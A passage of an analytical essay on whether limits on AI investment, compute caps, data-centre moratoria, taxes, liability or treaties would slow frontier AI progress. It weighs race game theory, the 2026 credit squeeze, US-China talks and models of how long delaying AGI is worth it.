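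Ho attributes DeepSeek's success to the general speed of software progress, probably with some help from distillation. Neither explanation requires that scarcity made DeepSeek's researchers more inventive. Distillation also needs a stronger model to learn from, so a limit that held back the leaders would slow the followers too. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. It made progress without a larger training run, but it had one of the world's largest budgets for experiments.

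Open models from low-budget developers have trailed the best closed models by some months. When money is scarce, ingenuity can make up for some of the lost compute and so shorten the delay from a funding cut, but these developers' record does not show that it can remove the delay.

### Overhang

Some opponents of a pause argue that it would create an overhang, and that progress would jump suddenly when the pause was lifted. An overhang is unused potential, such as idle chips or untried methods.

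A law could forbid training runs larger than today's but let companies go on buying chips and improving their methods. If efficiency tripled each year, effective compute would reach 9 times its present level after two years, compared with 225 times without the law. If the limit were then lifted all at once, developers could use the chips they had collected to make up the missing factor of 25 in a single training run. They would get no further than they would have without the law, unless it had led them to put more effort into methods. But nobody would have been able to study the models in between, which matters if, as Belrose argued, the danger lies mainly in sudden jumps.

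A spending freeze would leave less potential for a rapid catch-up afterwards. Developers would not have bought the extra chips, so after two years they would need about 12 times the budget to return to the old trend. They would also need data centres to house the chips, and a gigawatt-scale one takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. If experiments depend on compute, methods would also have improved more slowly during the freeze.

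That protection would be weaker if the limit applied only to frontier developers, because factories would keep making chips for everyone else and the developers could rent them as soon as the limit ended. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute is probably outside the frontier laboratories, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year. A large jump therefore requires chip production to continue, methods to keep improving and the limit to end suddenly. A government can avoid a sudden end by raising the limit in steps, if it keeps control of the timing.

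### The AI winters

Funders have twice made large cuts to AI. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that the field had fallen far short of its promises. He argued that methods that solved toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. The British government ended its support for AI research at most universities, and the US defence research agency DARPA also made cuts in the 1970s. The second withdrawal came in the late 1980s. Companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, but found them expensive to maintain. The market for the special computers that ran many of these systems collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could do the same work for less.

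Research continued on smaller budgets. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which is still the basic method for training neural networks. Three years later Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used it to read handwritten digits. Some of the ideas behind today's systems matured during the years when the field's commercial promises had disappeared.

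These episodes are weak evidence about what limiting investment would do today. Investors left because the methods had disappointed them, so nobody can separate the effect of less money from that of methods that had reached their limits. AI researchers also benefited from computers that kept getting faster because offices, banks and video gamers bought them. In 2012 a Toronto team used two gaming graphics cards to train the image-recognition network that helped start the present boom. AI companies are now among the main buyers of the most advanced chips. A deep cut in their spending would remove much of the funding for better chips, so compute per dollar would probably grow more slowly too.

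### The credit squeeze of autumn 2026

Investors became more reluctant to lend for AI in autumn 2026, though nobody had ordered a limit. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) had concluded that money was unlikely to be the immediate constraint. Lenders had provided nearly $50 billion for data centres and chips for Anthropic to use, under a plan the company announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. They accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the chip loan, which the chipmaker Broadcom had promised to support, and 8.5% on a riskier part without that promise.

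By October borrowing terms had worsened. Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply* reports that yields on a series of AI infrastructure loans and bonds had passed 10%, and that a large European bank was close to its lending limit for the sector. Lenders worried about contracts that let customers cancel if a data centre was late. Neoclouds, companies that borrow to buy chips and then rent them out, suffered most. CoreWeave, one of the largest, had $72 billion in liabilities. Its bonds fell sharply, and The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom* reports that investors put its chance of default above 60%.

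Interest rates rose for weak borrowers, but the AI industry's total fundraising did not visibly fall. CoreWeave sold debt at 9.75% early in the year, and buyers of the same bonds now demand more than 15%, according to Xataka's *El nuevo cuello de botella de la IA no son los chips*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. On a new loan of $10 billion, that difference would add more than $500 million a year in interest. Yet AI companies had raised $466 billion in debt by September, over four times as much as a year earlier. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reports that in one week in late October, SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion in shares.

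It is too early to tell from the current squeeze on lending how much reduced funding slows progress in AI capabilities, because loans refused now would affect models only from about 2028. Any slowdown before then will probably have another cause.

### Revenue in place of outside capital

A cut in investment affects a developer less if its revenue covers its costs. Anthropic's optimistic forecast for 2025 was a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to The Information as cited by Epoch AI. Its cash flow turned positive in the first half of 2026. OpenAI was further from covering its costs early that year. Its annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by February, but it had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. The gap may have narrowed as its revenue grew.

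Revenue covers AI companies' current spending more easily than the growth they plan. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and Epoch AI's *Publications* page puts its growth in such spending at 4 times a year, compared with 3 times at OpenAI. Few companies can raise sales that fast for long. Cunningham and colleagues still describe AI labs' budgets as financed largely by investors' expectations, which fits OpenAI in early 2026 better than Anthropic now.

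Even a developer that can afford to rent a data centre depends on another company being able to borrow the money to build it. For example, Nscale, an AI cloud provider, postponed its stock-market listing to December because potential lenders for a data centre it is building for Anthropic wanted tougher terms.

Suppose that losing outside capital slowed the growth of training budgets from 3.5 times a year to 2 times, which fast-growing revenue might still support. If efficiency kept tripling each year regardless, effective compute would grow 8.4 times a year and progress would continue at about 79% of its previous pace. If efficiency gains depended entirely on experimental compute, progress would continue at about 64% of that pace. Developers would therefore take roughly three to seven months longer to make what would have been a year's progress.

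## Can a limit on investment be made to hold?

If a limit slows only the developers who obey it, they lose customers, staff and investors to those who don't. Each developer and government therefore has to guess what its rivals will do before deciding whether to hold back.

### Why rivals race

Suppose two companies, or two countries, each choose whether to stop or race. The invented numbers below show how much one side values each outcome. In the last column, if either side races, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. This halves the value of every outcome except the one where both stop.

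| This side | The other side | Value if racing is safe | Value if racing has a 50% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | 6 | 6 |
| Races | Stops | 10 | 5 |
| Stops | Races | 2 | 1 |
| Races | Races | 5 | 2.5 |

If racing is safe, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 10 instead of 6 if the other side stops, and 5 instead of 2 if the other side races. So both race and get 5, although both would have preferred to stop and get 6. Promises to stop don't help, because each side gains by breaking them.

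With a 50% chance of catastrophe, a side that expects the other to stop gets a payoff of 6 by stopping and only 5 by racing, so it has no reason to cheat. But it still loses if it is the only one to stop, so stopping is the better choice only if it is at least 60% confident that the other will stop too. If the chance of catastrophe is 80%, 13% confidence is enough. An agreement also needs less trust if a catastrophe would hurt the winner more.

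Which game each side is playing depends on the danger it perceives. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that President Trump has called the fear of AI taking over a "hoax", and a leader who believes that is playing the game in the third column.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how much safety competing teams would give up. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

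If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in *n* when there are *n* teams. The teams settle where the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

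The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a maximum capability of 1.5.

| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

In the model, more teams and more enmity between them usually raise the risk. Surprisingly, so does knowing about rivals' progress, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions. This is a problem for proposals to have rivals inspect each other. But the model doesn't include agreements between teams, and inspection may be the only way to reach one.

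Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the length and risk of a race between three laboratories, from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms human scientists in every field. Without limits, the race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on the share of computing power used for capabilities research extends it to 69 months and reduces the risk to 4.1%. If only one laboratory adopts that share, its rivals slow down only partly and much of the benefit is lost. Requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting speed, still leaves a 53.6% risk.

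These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the rivalry so that the laboratories would choose to race that fast. The comparison between a lone pledge and a common rule is more useful than the probabilities. It is also useful to know that if every laboratory published its findings immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. Sharing methods in this way removes the reason to race, whereas in the older model, knowing how far a rival has got makes a race worse.

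People behave somewhat like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The stakes in a laboratory game are low, but the result suggests that those behind in AI development will be the hardest to bring into an agreement.

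### Refusing to invest

An investor who refuses to fund a developer hopes to reduce its funding or raise its cost of capital. The main problem is that other investors may replace most of the money.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, has used this reasoning to justify investing. He fears that AI could destroy humanity, and he co-founded the institute that published the 2023 call for a six-month pause. But he has argued that his money displaces that of investors who care less about safety, and that a shareholder can voice concerns from inside. If displacement is nearly complete, his investment adds little to capabilities, and any influence he gains has almost no downside. The argument is weaker when money is scarce. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, when few people had heard of the company, and an early backer may also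 attract others.

Once a company's shares trade publicly, a buyer pays the previous owner, not the company, so refusing to buy can affect the company only through the share price. When some investors refuse, the others must each hold more of the company, and they want a higher return for the risk of having more money in one place. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), found that the size of this effect depends mainly on how much wealth refuses, how large the shunned companies are, and how closely their returns follow the rest of the market. With realistic figures, the effect was too small to change what companies build. They also studied companies that had started or stopped being classed as ethical investments, and could not detect any change in the cost of capital.

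A standard portfolio model gives an idea of the size for AI. Suppose that investors want 6% a year above the safe rate for holding the whole market. AI companies make up a fifth of it, their returns have twice the market's variance, and the correlation with other shares is 0.8. If a fraction *f* of all wealth refuses to hold them, then

rise in required return = 6% × 2 × (1 − 0.8²) × 0.2 × *f*/(1 − *f*)

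If investors holding 10% of the world's wealth refused to invest, the companies would have to offer returns about 0.1 percentage points higher, or 0.9 points higher if investors holding half of it refused. By comparison, lenders' ordinary fear of losing money added more than five points to CoreWeave's borrowing costs in 2026.

Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that investors who want to change a company should buy its shares and vote. That works poorly in AI, because Anthropic's co-founders hold most of its votes and founders also control Meta and Alphabet. Refusing to invest has more effect in private fundraising, where a few backers supply a large sum and are hard to replace. But the six companies that funded Anthropic's private placement sell chips or computing to the industry, so they have every reason to keep investing. Investors in general showed no reluctance when Anthropic listed its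 shares in November.

### Taxes and liability

A tax on AI computing leaves companies to decide which uses to give up, and it applies to reinvested revenue as well as to outside capital. A company with a fixed budget that pays a 25% tax can afford 20% less computing. Effective compute has recently grown about 15-fold a year, assuming efficiency triples annually, so the tax would set the company back by only a month. A tax that doubled the price would set it back by three months. The rate would have to rise every year to keep slowing progress, and companies would book their computing in countries without the tax.

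Liability, which Buterin and Aguirre both favour, should discourage dangerous projects and leave harmless ones alone. It fails for the worst harms because a company can lose no more than it owns, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of doing $100 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $1 trillion. A developer worth $1.5 trillion has an expected loss of only $15 billion, and will go ahead if it expects to earn more than that.

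As a partial remedy, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic, and that developers be required to carry insurance. This would make companies pay for some of the risk before a catastrophe happens, but judges would have to estimate how close an accident came to disaster. Victims can already sue over many kinds of harm under existing law. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, added audits, but Gan points out that it has no penalties and no limit on speed.

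### Conditions on public research money, and two precedents

A government can restrict research by attaching conditions to its grants, without banning the research by law. For AI, such conditions would miss most of the spending, since companies pay for nearly all frontier development. But governments have used them in biology, and that history shows when other funders pay for the work instead.

In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Supporters of this "gain-of-function" research hoped it would reveal which viruses might cause a pandemic, while critics feared an accident would start one. The pause halted 21 projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted ten of them, and the government lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a special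 review for this kind of work.

The pause stopped some research for three years because few other funders were eager to take over experiments that need expensive high-containment laboratories and lead to no obvious product. But its definition of covered research left gaps. In 2016, the NIH decided that the pause did not apply to bat coronavirus experiments it was partly funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a decision that critics still dispute. The pause also could not restrict laboratories funded by someone other than the federal government.

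When the US limited funding for stem-cell research, by contrast, other funders paid for work that the federal government would not. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. He said there were more than 60 such lines, but only about 21 proved usable. Research funded from other sources stayed legal. Private donors paid for new lines at Harvard, and in 2004 Californians voted for $3 billion in state bonds to fund stem-cell research over about ten years. That averaged $300 million a year, when the NIH was spending roughly $40 million a year on human embryonic stem-cell research.

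Replacement funding was slow to take effect. Lawsuits blocked California's bonds until 2007, and scientists with both kinds of funding had to buy duplicate equipment to keep the work separate. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern used citations in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012) to estimate how much research Americans would otherwise have produced. Actual output fell 35–40% short of that estimate, mostly between 2001 and 2003, then recovered, chiefly through researchers at elite universities and those with foreign partners. So the limit delayed American work by a few years without ending it, and moved it towards institutions with rich donors and foreign collaborators.

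AI research resembles stem-cell research more than research on dangerous viruses, because other people badly want the results. It is also harder to limit than either, because private funders would already be paying for it when a limit on public money began, whereas stem-cell research took years to reach that point.

### Refusing to permit data centres

A data centre needs land, power and permission to build, which makes it easier to stop than a transfer of money. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 to halt new AI data centres across the United States. Most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, said he would not help hand the lead in AI to China.

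The bill's prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that current and newly elected members then held a press conference to demand its passage. One of them, Jim McGovern, is the senior Democrat on the House Rules Committee, which largely decides which bills reach a vote. But Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house.

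Much of the support for the moratorium has little to do with AGI. Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine complained about electricity prices, pollution and strain on the grid. Such concerns help to assemble a majority, but companies could satisfy many of these voters by building their own power stations. The moratorium would then lose supporters even though the danger from AI had not changed. The bill would also end the moratorium once Congress enacts a law that protects the public from AI. The same majority decides what counts as protection, so a weak law might be enough.

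State rules are easier to avoid because a company can build its data centers in another state. Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets the grid operator cut off large new electricity users in an emergency. The law makes those users bear some of the strain they put on the grid, but it does not limit how many can connect.

A national moratorium would push data centre construction abroad and encourage owners to put better chips into buildings they already have. Trump wants to keep the industry at home and may block construction abroad. After his trip to Asia in November, he said he would forbid American companies to build data centres outside the United States, though he had not yet discussed it with his advisers, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. Combined with a moratorium, the ban would leave American companies nowhere to build, although foreign companies could still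 build abroad and rent out the capacity.

### Caps on training compute, and a treaty to enforce them

A cap on training compute applies no matter who pays, so displacement cannot weaken it. Aguirre proposes limiting the training of a model to 10²⁷ operations, and also limiting how fast anyone may run one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter cap. Its draft treaty, written by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Training DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow.

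The United States and China would lead the coalition and sit on its governing council. Members would find existing chips through company records, intelligence services, power use and informers, and track new ones from the few factories that make them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored building. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running permitted models or training new ones.

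The chip limit is so low because a fairly small hidden site could otherwise reach 10²⁴ operations quickly. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take two years to reach that total. A site with 1,000 chips could do it in 12 days while drawing about 1.4 megawatts, no more than many ordinary industrial buildings. The same site would need over 30 years to reach Aguirre's 10²⁷. Finishing in four months would take about 100,000 chips and 140 megawatts, which is much harder to hide. A high cap is therefore easy to verify, but it allows training beyond what may be safe. Lowering it improves safety only if inspectors can find almost every small collection of chips.

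Better methods weaken either version every year, so Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or would make verification harder. This is the most intrusive part of their plan. It is also the hardest to enforce, because a researcher can work out a new training method at home, while chips have to be made in a factory. The draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to find such work.

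Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for a treaty. They also accept that a treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, expose commercial and military secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They consider these drawbacks acceptable because they put the chance of extinction without a treaty at 10% or more. Someone who puts that chance at one in 10,000 would have good reason to reject the treaty.

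### The United States and China

How long one country could pause alone without losing its lead depends on how far ahead it is. Scher and colleagues guessed in late 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Amodei's more recent range is six to twelve months. Neither figure is a measurement, and the size of the lead depends on whether one compares released models, unreleased models or the chips to build the next generation. The American lead is larger in chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably "many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

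America's lead over China in AI gives each government a reason to refuse a limit. Americans fear losing a lead they might not recover, while a limit at today's level would make China's second place permanent. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and he regards this as an obstacle to cooperation. If the experiment on falling behind is a guide, the country in second place would also feel more pressure to take risks.

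Trump argues that America must have the technology because otherwise China will. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that in November he told CBS he did not mind guardrails but would not accept rules that put the country in "a deep second position". He also claimed that China has no guardrails, but Chinese law has required companies to register public chatbots and submit them to security assessments since 2023. Those rules are largely about content and social stability, however, and neither China nor the United States limits how capable a model may be.

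At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The next round of talks was due in November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives Bessent's aims for it, which included sharing ways of testing advanced models and keeping people in control. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

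When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that a human should take part in any decision to launch a major military operation. Trump later said they would also create some common safety mechanisms, but gave few details. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same meeting Xi asked for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. Three days before the meeting, the US had tightened export controls to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. None of the reported agreements limits investment, training or the pace of progress.

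The incident channel would still be useful practice for a treaty on compute, which would need similar reporting. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Under a compute treaty, though, a government may gain nothing from admitting to a secret training run, whereas it does gain something from a warning about a runaway agent.

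Countries would find it hard to verify each other's spending on AI. American companies publish accounts, but a state can pay for chips through its army, its banks or subsidised electricity, and outsiders can't add it all up. Large data centres can be detected from satellite images and power use. It is harder to establish what the chips are doing without inspectors or special hardware, particularly because reinforcement learning, like serving customers, involves a model answering huge numbers of questions. Research ideas are the hardest to observe. Two governments that wanted to limit each other's investment in AI would therefore probably have to limit chips instead.

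The race itself also increases distrust. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would make it much harder for the two countries to work together on safety and would encourage secrecy.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that countries rely on threats when they don't trust each other. They expect that if a country were about to gain control of a superintelligence, its frightened rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, ending with missile strikes on data centres. They expect this threat to deter every country from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In the payoff table, sabotage would reduce the 10 that a side gets from racing alone. If that payoff fell below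 6, neither side would want to break a joint halt.

A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project works only if governments can tell when to carry it out. They can see a missile launch, but a data centre where a model has begun to improve itself looks from outside like any other busy data centre. A government that waits for certainty may strike too late, and one that strikes early may start a war over an ordinary product. Stolen or copied weights would also survive an attack on the data centre. Deterrence therefore needs much of the same information as a treaty, and mistakes in that information have worse consequences. Deterrence may still support a treaty, because fear of sabotage gives both governments a reason to accept inspectors.

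### Whom a limit would serve

Some critics suspect that leading developers ask for limits to protect their position. In 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of exaggerating the danger to bring about rules that would burden open-source competitors. Yann LeCun made a similar charge that year against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Le Pogam repeated the charge in 2026 about Amodei's proposed law.

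The economics are plausible. A rule that costs every developer $50 million a year would take about half a per cent of what Anthropic now spends on computing in a quarter, but half of all the money raised by a start-up with $100 million. Leading companies might also profit from slowing down together. In Gan's model, the laboratories do best as a group under the common rule, because they no longer have to outrun one another. The calculation leaves out their customers, who would wait years longer for better products. Private agreements to restrict output are suspect under competition law for this reason, so it is safer for a government to control a limit on the pace of AI than for the companies bound by it to do so.

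But many of the people who ask for limits have no business to protect. Hinton and Bengio run no frontier company, and Coxon gave up his job in one. Limits also don't always favour the leading companies. Under a fixed cap on compute, followers would eventually reach the same ceiling and compete on price, which would hurt a company that has committed $895 billion to computing in the expectation of staying ahead. Licences with high fixed costs, or exemptions that only established firms can qualify for, are a better sign of self-interest. Suspicion of self-interest is therefore more a reason to examine who wrote a rule and whom it exempts than a reason to reject limits altogether.

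## What a delay costs and what it gains

Delaying AGI gives people more time to make it safe, but people keep dying of causes that AGI might end. In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. A step risk is the one-time danger of a transition, such as the chance that building superintelligence causes a catastrophe. A state risk builds up for as long as people remain in a situation. Without superintelligence, they remain exposed to disease, war and pandemics.

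A delay always prolongs exposure to the state risk. It lowers the step risk only if people use the time to make AI safer, so whether to delay depends on how large the two risks are and how fast safety work reduces the step risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily accepting a step risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

### When a year's delay pays

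Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if developers build AGI now, *m* the share of people who die each year from causes AGI might end, and *r* the cut in *p* that a year's delay buys. If developers build AGI now, people now alive survive with probability 1 − *p*. If they wait a year, a share *m* dies first and the rest face the lower risk *p* − *r*. Waiting saves more of them if (1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + *r*) is greater than 1 − *p*, which means

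*r* > (1 − *p*) × *m* / (1 − *m*)

According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of everyone alive. If *p*, the probability that AGI kills everyone, is 20%, AGI would have an 80% chance of saving those 62 million people, so a year's delay loses about 50 million expected lives. To offset that loss, the delay has to cut the risk to all eight billion people by about 0.6 percentage points.

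A delay can't remove more risk than there is, so under the formula a year's delay can do people now alive more good than harm only if *p* is greater than *m*. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe below 0.75% therefore has no reason to wait on those people's behalf.

| Assumptions | Smallest cut in risk that makes a year's delay pay |
|---|---|
| 20% risk, AGI would end all deaths | 0.60 points |
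| 1% risk, AGI would end all deaths | 0.75 points |
| 80% risk, AGI would end all deaths | 0.15 points |
| 20% risk, AGI would end half of deaths | 0.30 points |
| 20% risk, future generations count fully, other extinction risks total 0.05% a year | 0.04 points |

If AGI prevented only half of deaths, the threshold would halve, because the other deaths would happen with or without a delay. Slow distribution of new cures makes less difference, because a year's delay in building AGI would still put off every cure by a year. Whether AGI would stop ageing matters more. Most people who die in a given year are old, so if AGI could cure diseases but not ageing, those people would lose fewer years to a delay than the average person would lose in a catastrophe.

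The answer depends most on how much weight future generations get. If their lives count as much as ours, this year's ordinary deaths barely affect the total, because humanity continues after them. The state risk that matters is then the chance that something other than AI ends humanity. At the table's assumed chance of about 5% over a century, even a tiny improvement in safety justifies a year's wait.

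The gain from waiting usually shrinks as researchers solve the easier problems. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and each year of work removes a quarter of the remaining risk. The first year removes 5 percentage points, but the eighth removes only 0.67, less than the 0.74 needed to justify another year of delay. The best delay is therefore seven years, after which the risk is 2.7%.

### AI as a remedy for other catastrophes

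Advanced AI might also protect people from other catastrophes, for example by designing vaccines quickly or helping governments avoid a war. This possibility is the best argument against delay for people who care mainly about the distant future. Bostrom expects state risk to grow as other powerful technologies appear, and he lists longer exposure to such dangers as one way a pause could do harm.

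The size of the state risk also depends on where development stops. A pause could leave the world with AI that helps people make biological weapons but is not good enough to protect anyone from them. If that raised the annual chance of extinction from 0.05% to 0.5%, the threshold in the last row of the table would rise tenfold, to 0.4 points. Governments could avoid some of this by pausing earlier, or by continuing to improve protective tools during the pause. Vaccines, cleaner air and secure software lower the state risk, which makes waiting less dangerous. In this respect AI-based countermeasures support restraint, as long as they don't require the systems that restraint forbids.

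### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much danger people should accept in return for becoming richer. He assumes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a constant annual chance of ending humanity. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. If the annual risk is 1%, the expected loss of life from running the AI for another year is worth 6% of a year's consumption. Growth adds 10%, so running it is worthwhile. At a 2% risk, the loss is 12%, and people should switch the AI off at once.

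At a 1% annual risk of extinction, when people should stop the AI depends on how much they value further wealth once they are rich. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should then run the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer but carries a 33% chance of extinction. Economists often assume instead that the value of extra consumption falls faster, so that well-being approaches a ceiling. Under one standard version of that assumption, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a total risk of 4%. Even unlimited wealth would not justify a much larger risk, because people who are already rich gain little from more money but could still lose their lives.

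Longer lives don't lose value in this way. Jones reported to a meeting of economists in July 2025 that people whose well-being has an upper limit should accept a one-time extinction risk of 2% or less for growth alone, but about 25% if AI also halves mortality. The economic case for hurrying therefore depends mainly on medicine. Medical progress from weaker AI would reduce the harm from a delay. Much of the industry's spending is not closely related to medicine.

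Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to allow pauses for safety work. According to a correction in August 2025, the program had found solutions that were only locally optimal, and in some cases the best choice included a pause after all. The results of such models can therefore change because of a programming error as well as a disputed assumption.

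### How much to spend on safety

Safety research might lower the risk from AI without delaying its development. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares this risk with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least as large. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

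Jones acknowledges that the comparison has limits, since the pandemic was short and few people think 4% was exactly the right amount. He therefore uses a model to calculate the best amount directly. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best amount is 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

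In ten million simulations with other plausible values, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, without counting future generations. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of them. For the United States, 1% of GDP is roughly $290 billion a year. That is about 40% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest in 2026, and far more than anyone now spends on AI safety.

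In a third of the simulations, the best choice was to spend nothing, usually because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Jones's test for whether spending is worthwhile multiplies the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and the value of the lives at stake as a fraction of annual GDP. If the result is below 1, spending isn't worthwhile. In the main case, where the risk is 1%, the result is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It falls to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1%.

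The least certain of these numbers is how much spending can improve safety. Nobody has spent even 1% of GDP on making AI safe, and most of a sudden increase might be wasted because the field has few experienced researchers. Even so, the model gives a good reason to spend far more than at present and find out what the money achieves.

### How long to wait

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He asks what would be best for people now alive and leaves future generations to separate work. He assumes that if AGI succeeds, everyone's death rate will fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. People now have about 40 years left on average. Launching AGI immediately would therefore give them a longer expected life than never launching it, unless the chance that it kills everyone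 exceeds 97%. If success added only 20 years to their lives, that threshold would be 33%.

The 97% figure doesn't mean that anyone should accept such a risk when waiting could lower it. For that choice, Bostrom derives

best delay = (1/*k*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *k*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *k* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the death rates before and after AGI. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Very fast safety progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress usually makes it pointless, so the longest delays lie in between.

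Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5% a year, the constant death rate at which people would live another 40 years on average. Only about 0.75% of people die each year, because most deaths come later in life. The table shows the results of his formula with both rates.

| Risk at the start | Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Best delay if 2.5% die each year | Best delay if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|---|
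| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
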